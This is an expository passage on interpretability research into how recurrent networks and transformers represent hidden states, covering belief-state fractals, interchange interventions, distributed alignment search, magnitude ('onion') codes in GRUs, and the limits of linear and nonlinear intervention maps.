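*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a task whose correct answer is known exactly. A simulated walker takes 20 steps on a square grid and has to finish where it started. The network reads up to eight of the walker's moves and predicts the next one. The probabilities of the next move depend only on the walker's position and the number of steps remaining. For example, a walker four squares to the right of its starting point with 12 steps remaining moves left with probability 0.44, up or down with probability 0.22 each, and right with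 probability 0.11.

If the walker is at (x, y) with τ steps left, two numbers determine these probabilities, artanh((x + y)/τ) and artanh((x − y)/τ), where artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. The paper reports on 60 LSTMs and GRUs, with 16 to 256 hidden units per layer, trained on this task and two harder versions, one with two possible destinations and one with obstacles on the grid. Nearly all the networks predicted about as well as possible.

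In the simplest task, the hidden states formed a dome-shaped, nearly two-dimensional surface when plotted on three principal components. LSTMs and GRUs gave almost the same shape. A linear map from the two numbers that determine the next move explained about 91% of the variance of the top layer's states. With two destinations, three numbers determine the next move, and the states formed a three-dimensional bowl.

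The surface is partly a product of the analysis, because the paper averaged the states over all routes that reach the same position at the same time. This removes any variation due to the route. The paper also judged the dome's dimension from the plot. Estimating the intrinsic dimension would have been a more direct test.

In the harder tasks, linear maps from the hidden states to the known variables worked much better than linear maps in the other direction. Position and time could be read almost perfectly from the hidden states of all but the smallest networks. But a linear map from position and time to the hidden states explained only 48% to 79% of the states' variance across the three tasks, and with obstacles, the numbers that determine the next move explained just 13%. The hidden states contained the known variables, mixed with a good deal of other variation.

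Networks with a built-in set of states would offer another way to check whether Isomap or an autoencoder finds a set that is known to be there. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues also trained networks with 512 and 1,024 units to follow two chaotic systems, the Lorenz and Dadras systems, and recovered the systems' paths by projecting onto a subspace that training had already fixed. Their result therefore does not show that an analyst could discover the subspace.

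### Belief states

A curved surface looks flat from close up, but some networks have states that form a fractal, a set in which smaller copies of a pattern appear inside larger ones at every scale. The clearest examples come from networks that predict the output of a hidden Markov model. An observer who sees only the output can't be sure of the model's hidden state and can at best keep a probability for each possible one. This list of probabilities is called the belief state.

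Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule for updating a belief state η, written as a row vector, after the symbol x:

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)

The entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that a model in state i moves to state j and produces x. The 1 is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

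Their main example, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states and the letters a, b and c. With the settings used in this research, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces the letter that belongs to its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. The update gives these beliefs:

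| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| a | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| a, a | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| a, b | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| b, a | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Three probabilities that sum to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about a different state. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller triangle inside it. All beliefs after the letter a therefore lie in one small triangle. Those after b and then a lie in a smaller triangle inside that one, and so on without end.

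Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next letter and recorded the 64 numbers in its final layer after every input sequence. They then used linear regression to map these numbers to the correct beliefs, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to only 20% of the data still worked on new sequences. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so regression does not produce a fractal from just any high-dimensional data.

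A network trained on Mess3 might contain the fractal only because it has to output the next-letter probabilities, which are a scaled-down copy of the belief. The probability that the next letter is an a, for example, is 0.114 + 0.659 × (the probability of state 1), and the other letters work the same way. Shai and colleagues tested whether this was the reason with a stream like Elman's exclusive-or bits, where different beliefs often give the same next-bit probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. For this stream, the researchers had to combine the activations of all layers, because the final layer alone did not contain the full geometry.

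### Belief states in recurrent networks

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the test to LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks with tanh units. Each had four layers of 64 hidden units. After training, the researchers ran every possible sequence of up to eight symbols through the network, joined the activations of the four layers, and fitted one linear map (plus a constant) from them to the beliefs. For Mess3, a map from 256 numbers had to fit 9,840 sequences. All the architectures reproduced the fractal.

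They also used processes that no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate. One of them, the Bloch Walk, can be generated by a single quantum bit, and its belief states lie in a flat disc. The belief states of another, the Moon process, lie along curves. The networks are ordinary, and "quantum" refers only to the mathematics that gives the shortest description of the data. One linear map again recovered the correct shape in each type of network.

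For the LSTM and the transformer, Riechers and colleagues compared the cosines between pairs of recovered beliefs with the correct cosines, and found an R² of 0.99 to 1.00 for all three processes. Because the cosines come from the fitted beliefs, this mostly shows that the map fitted well. When they fitted the beliefs of a simpler model with a memory of only three symbols, the R² was between 0.36 and 0.88.

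For another process, recurrent networks represented more than next-symbol predictions. The process has only two symbols, so a single number gives its next-symbol probabilities, but the networks represented beliefs about its state that vary in three dimensions. These beliefs are useful because later predictions can depend on differences between them that don't affect the next prediction.

### Why neither a tree nor a list of axes is enough

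A cluster tree of Mess3 beliefs would show groups within groups, but no height at which to cut it would be better than the rest, because every group contains a similar arrangement of smaller ones. The groups need not correspond to letters. After a long run of b's and then one a, state 2 is still more likely than state 1, at 0.57 against 0.40. After a long run of a's and then one b, the two probabilities are reversed. The beliefs after an a and those after a b therefore overlap in the middle, and no straight line can separate them. The tree also leaves out where the smaller triangles lie within the larger ones, which determines the predictions.

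Two principal components reconstruct the Mess3 beliefs perfectly, but they would do the same for points spread evenly over the triangle. Mess3 is also symmetric in its three states, so the beliefs vary equally in every direction within the triangle and the choice of axes is arbitrary. The intrinsic dimension does distinguish a fractal from a filled triangle. In Kolen's example with three symbols, each rule halves all distances, so the resulting set consists of three half-size copies of itself. Doubling the radius triples the number of close pairs, which gives a dimension of log₂ 3, or about 1.58. The ring gave the same value at large radii, but the fractal gives it at every scale.

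The three Mess3 updates, one for each symbol, describe the set more fully, since applying them repeatedly generates all of it. An analyst who starts from the recorded states therefore needs a hypothesis about the process that produced the data.

### Trained and untrained networks

Contraction alone produces nested clusters in a random network, so they are not evidence of learning. The linear map is a stricter test because it requires each history to land in the right place. Randomly initialised networks did much worse on this test in all of Riechers and colleagues' comparisons. On the Bloch Walk, training reduced the error for the LSTM and the transformer by more than 80%. Most of this reduction came early in training, and the fit improved as the networks' predictions improved.

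This is probably partly because the effects of letters on a belief don't add up. Changing the first of two letters from c to a raises the probability of state 1 by 0.38 if the second letter is a, but by 0.30 if it is b. A network with small random weights is nearly linear, so its state is close to a sum of contributions from each letter, and a linear map of that sum can't reproduce effects that depend on combinations of letters. Random weights as large as the trained ones would therefore have been a stronger baseline.

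The match to the ideal beliefs has limits even after training. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, and the error of the linear map kept falling. But in one transformer trained for 100 million steps, the error began to rise again and then levelled off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network may be converging on a representation close to the ideal one, which a transformer of finite size can't express exactly. A fractal that looks right may also not be the correct one, since Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that intermediate layers of transformers can contain related but different fractals.

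The shape of the set of states depends on the task as well as the data. The networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* had to generate a hidden Markov model's output from noise, so they had no observations to infer a hidden state from. During training, their states first settled at a single point, then went through an unstable period and ended up on stable orbits rather than in a triangle of beliefs.

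### Several hidden causes at once

Real data usually have many hidden causes, and a joint belief about them can need a great many dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into one stream. Each symbol in the stream stood for a combination of five hidden symbols. A joint belief about the five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The transformers used about 10, with the five beliefs in orthogonal subspaces. Recurrent networks may arrange such beliefs differently.

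The linear map requires the correct beliefs as labels, and nobody has these for natural language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to do without them. The method groups the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder, then tests whether the activity in each group fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. On a small transformer trained on five known processes, it found all five, with an average R² of 0.61 on new data. This is accurate enough to suggest which beliefs a network might represent, but not to confirm the fine structure of a fractal. The paper also applies the method to the language model Gemma-2-9B, using other tests because the correct beliefs are unknown.

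## Testing axes by intervention, and codes based on magnitude

Recovering belief states from a network's hidden states with a linear map shows that the hidden states contain this information, but the network may never use it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for calling part of a system a representation of some property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. Clusters, components and regressions provide evidence only for the first condition. Testing the second requires changing the hidden state, as Hawes and Nolan did by holding PC1 and PC2 fixed.

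### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention takes the new value from another input, so the researcher doesn't have to make one up. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and replaces one part of the base's hidden state with the same part of the source's. The network then continues from the altered state. If that part holds a certain variable, the output should be correct for the base input with that variable changed to its value in the source. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which this happens.

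In Elman's network, the base could be "boy who boys chase" and the source "boys". Suppose we replace the base's score on PC2, which seemed to mark the number of the main subject, with the source's score. If the network uses PC2 to track that number, it should now predict a plural verb instead of a singular one. It should still not predict "who", which can follow "boys" but not the base. If "who" becomes likely, the swap has changed more than number.

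Swapping the whole hidden state, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calls whole-state patching, would be useless as a test here because the output would always match the source's. A swap is informative only if it changes one variable and leaves the others unchanged.

Swapping a part can also create a state that the network never reaches by itself. Suppose a network stores an angle on a ring of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the state at (1, 0) and the second from the state at (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is off the ring, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping coordinates will eventually create unfamiliar states from almost any set of states, and they found such states with three common intervention methods. The change is harmless if it doesn't affect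 the rest of the network, but misleading if it produces the expected output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

### Distributed alignment search

The part to swap need not be a hidden unit or a principal component. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1:

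h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means yes. The network is right for all four inputs, and (1, 1) gives 0.08. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping h₁ would change the answer to yes if h₁ held the first input. But the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which still means no, because the weights have rotated the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden state back, its coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂, and swapping the first one gives the right answer.

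Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation:

1. Write down an algorithm the network might use, and decide how many rotated dimensions to give each of its variables.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation.
3. Rotate the hidden states for a base and a source, swap the dimensions for one variable, rotate back, and let the network continue.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
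5. Measure the accuracy on new pairs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied a language model that had learned whether one sentence follows from another. They scored 100% when they swapped the variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". On closer analysis, however, the swapped part consisted of two separate codes for the identities of the words. The perfect score therefore didn't show that the network had already worked out the relation between the words.

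A rotation also preserves right angles, so DAS looks for variables in orthogonal subspaces. In the earlier 60-degree example, a moves the state along (1, 0) and b moves it along (0.5, 0.87). Suppose the base has a = −1 and b = 1, and the source has a = 1 and b = −1. If we swap the coordinate along a's direction, a becomes 0 instead of 1, because that coordinate also contains half of b. If we swap the coordinate at right angles to b's direction, a becomes 1, but b falls from 1 to 0. Swapping a single rotated dimension therefore can't give a its source value and leave b unchanged, even though both variables are encoded linearly.

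A low score may therefore mean that the variables are oblique rather than absent. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) studies recurrent networks that count objects, and replaces the rotation with an invertible symmetric matrix and a shift, which can handle oblique axes.

### Three hypotheses about a network that repeats

Using even a general linear map means assuming that each variable has its own direction or subspace. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Its weak form is that networks encode some concepts this way, and its strong form is that they encode all concepts this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that evidence that one feature is linear is not enough to conclude that another is.

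Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a counterexample to the strong form. They trained GRUs to read a random sequence of one to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat it. While repeating the sequence, the network receives each of its outputs as the next input. The hidden state at the end of reading has to hold the whole sequence, so they intervened there.

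Their first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace. They learned a rotation and which rotated dimensions belong to each position, since positions might need different numbers of dimensions. To test the hypothesis, they chose a target sequence, such as BDAC, and some positions to swap, such as the first and third. The base sequence matched the target at all the other positions (XDYC), and the source sequence matched it only at the swapped positions (BQAR). If the swap succeeds, the network outputs BDAC.

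The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. This would suit a network that receives its own outputs, because after producing B it could look up the pair BD and produce D. Pairs alone are not enough when a token occurs twice, so the network would also need something else.

These are the average results over five training runs, as proportions correct:

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
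|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network repeats the sequence | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swap: one subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap: one subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Change at a position-specific magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The hypothesis of separate subspaces fits the largest networks perfectly, and the hypothesis of pairs fits networks with 256 units or more. Neither explains how the two smallest networks solve the task.

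Csordás and colleagues formed their third hypothesis by looking at the GRU's gates, which control how much each step overwrites a hidden unit. In a network with 1,024 units, different groups of units closed their gates sharply at different positions, so each group kept a different token. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token changed the state less than the one before. They concluded that the small networks might store a token's position as a magnitude.

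### How a magnitude code works

A single hidden unit can show the idea. Suppose it has to store three signs in order: plus, minus, plus. It multiplies them by 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and adds them up:

1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91

To read them back, it takes the sign of the total and subtracts that sign at its own scale, then repeats:

| Remaining total | Sign | Subtract |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | + | 1 |
| −0.09 | − | −0.1 |
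| 0.01 | + | 0.01 |

All eight combinations of signs give different totals, so the unit stores three variables along one direction. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the layers come off one at a time. It differs from superposition, in which features have separate but overlapping directions.

The linear methods can't separate the three signs in this code. PCA would find one component with 100% of the variance, and the first sign would account for 99% of that. Swapping the only dimension would swap all three signs at once. You can't recover the second sign with a single threshold on the total, because from the lowest of the eight totals to the highest, the second sign is minus, minus, plus, plus, minus, minus, plus, plus.

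Although reading the code is nonlinear, writing to it is still simple because the state is a weighted sum. To change the second sign from minus to plus, we add 0.2, whatever the other signs are.

A contracting network also stores its inputs at shrinking scales, but with the latest input at the largest scale. An onion code that starts with the first token needs that token at the largest scale, and a GRU can do this by closing its gates. Csordás and colleagues also built a toy network in which each token had 0.4 times the scale of the one before. With any factor below 0.5, the first remaining token has a larger scale than all later tokens combined (here the later ones add up to 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 0.67 times its scale). All five training runs solved the task.

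To test for the code in the GRUs, the researchers learned one vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. To replace a token at position j, they added

s(j) × (vector of the new token − vector of the old token)

with s(j) = gγʲ + βj + b, where every hidden unit has its own g, γ, β and b. The vectors stay the same for all positions, so only the scale depends on position. This worked for 83% of replacements with 48 units and 87% with 64. When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, so that the intervention couldn't learn how the scale decays, the accuracy fell to 21%.

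More evidence came from attempts to read the sequence from the hidden state of the 64-unit networks. A linear map recovered the whole sequence only 1% of the time, and a small nonlinear network 4%. A newly trained GRU recovered it 98% of the time when it received its own outputs, but 25% when it didn't. A decoder built to subtract one scaled token vector after another recovered it 97% of the time. The hidden state therefore contained the sequence, but a decoder needed to remove each token before reading the next.

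The researchers then trained other 64-unit GRUs that received no feedback while repeating. These networks also solved the task, but the swap for pairs now worked 95% of the time and the magnitude intervention only 41%. DAS can therefore find linear subspaces in a network this small, so its failure on the original networks was probably not a weakness of the method. A shortage of units also can't be the full explanation for the onion code, because networks of the same size managed without it when they had no feedback to peel off the layers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the code saves space, since 30 symbols at nine positions would otherwise need 270 distinguishable directions.

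### Later work and state-space models

A magnitude code need not keep each token's direction fixed. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) studied codes for the speech sounds in a word. Each sound's contribution shrank at later positions, as in an onion code, but its direction also changed. An intervention that both rotated and shrank the contribution worked about as well as the onion intervention at early positions, and much better from the fourth position on. The original onion formula may therefore be a special case that works for short sequences.

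Other networks store position differently. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined parts of a transformer that write position into its internal state. Their outputs encoded position along a smooth curve in two dimensions, and the size of those outputs correlated only weakly with position (at most 0.31).

State-space models are more likely to develop onion codes, because they carry a gated recurrent state. Csordás and colleagues thought this was possible but didn't test it. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains that Mamba, a state-space model, has a gate that nearly resets the state when the gate is high and preserves the state when it is low. Mamba computes this gate from only the current token's representation, whereas a GRU's gate also depends on its hidden state. Mamba's first layer would therefore have trouble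 closing its gate gradually over a sequence, but later layers could do so if earlier ones supplied the position.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) intervened on the recurrent states of three generations of Mamba by removing the part of the state along one direction and adding the same amount along another. This tests directions but keeps the magnitude, so it wouldn't reveal an onion code. A direct test for onion codes in state-space models still seems to be missing.

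### When two accounts both pass

The magnitude intervention also worked in the largest GRUs, with an accuracy of 0.94, although these networks have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the gates, which close in order in all the networks. Each hidden unit has its own scale in the intervention, so with many units the intervention can imitate groups of units whose gates close at different times.

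The results from networks without feedback support this explanation. Csordás and colleagues argue that a network can't use an onion code without feedback, yet the magnitude intervention succeeded 98% of the time in such networks with 1,024 units. Success in a large network is therefore very weak evidence of an onion code. It is much stronger evidence in a 64-unit network, where the same intervention fails when the code is linear.

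The linear account is better for the largest networks. It is slightly more accurate, and it implies something stronger, that each position can be changed without affecting the others. A linear map could also read the whole sequence from these networks' hidden states 99% of the time. The 128-unit networks are harder to classify. Swaps based on pairs worked 54% of the time and swaps based on magnitudes 89%, but a linear map could read 31% of the sequences, so these networks may mix the two codes.

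Enlarging a later token's contribution until it exceeds the first token's could distinguish the two accounts. If the network uses an onion code, it should then output the later token too early, whereas if it uses separate subspaces, the order should stay the same.

This problem also arises in other networks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily determine where the network represents each variable. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports that interventions on Mamba-2 don't identify a unique location for the mechanism it studied. It compares the effect of each chosen set of units with that of random sets of the same size, which is a useful minimum test for any claim about location.

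### Maps that can make anything pass

DAS could learn a nonlinear map instead of a rotation to handle nonlinear codes, but this can make the test uninformative. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hidden state never loses information about the input and that each possible output can be produced from some hidden state.

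In this proof, each hidden state identifies its input, so a flexible map can calculate the algorithm's variable from the hidden state and store the result in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse of the map can turn the new combination of coordinates into a hidden state from which the network gives the required output. The intervention then succeeds whether or not the network ever calculated the variable.

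Sutter, Minder and colleagues also found this problem in practice. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a nonlinear map, interventions worked 100% of the time on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On small random networks for comparing pairs of inputs, intervention accuracy was over 80%.

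Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss codes like the onion, but almost any interpretation will pass if they allow every map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues don't offer a general rule for deciding which maps to allow.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They even grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the network's outputs. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new circumstances, and that an arbitrary map gives little reason to expect accurate predictions. In one of Sutter, Minder and colleagues' own experiments, the map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data.

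This is a good reply, but it requires a stricter test than the usual one on new examples, because the flexible maps worked on new sentences as long as the names were familiar. The test data have to differ from the training data in a way that the algorithm should handle and a memorised map would not. An untrained network is also a useful baseline, as it is for clustering.

The objection weakens the onion result less than one might expect, because the magnitude intervention is far from an arbitrary map. For 64 hidden units, its 30 symbol vectors and four scale numbers per unit make 2,176 learned numbers, compared with 2,016 for a rotation in 64 dimensions. The intervention also failed in the small networks without feedback, as it should have. A stricter test would learn the scales from some positions and use the formula to predict the others.

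### Linear maps can mislead too

Limiting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that affects the output.

Suppose the first coordinate of the state is −1 after "man" and 1 after "woman", and does not affect the verb. The second coordinate is −1 after both words, and the network would produce a plural verb if it were positive. An oblique intervention can read the first coordinate but move the state along (1, 1). Replacing the value for "man" with the value for "woman" then moves the state from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the verb becomes plural. This wrongly suggests that the network uses gender to choose the verb's number. Intervening on an axis rotated by 45 degrees would move the state only to (0, 0), on the boundary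 between singular and plural. Relaxing orthogonality makes it easier to find oblique variables, but also easier to create false ones. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also give false results, under stricter conditions.

They found both kinds of direction in real language models. Their most worrying example is the carried 1 in two-digit addition, a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations couldn't find it, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. When they removed the two dimensions that this map used, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. If the model had relied on these two dimensions for the carried 1, removing them should have caused many more errors. The small drop doesn't prove that the model ignores them, though, because networks can sometimes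 compensate for a missing part.
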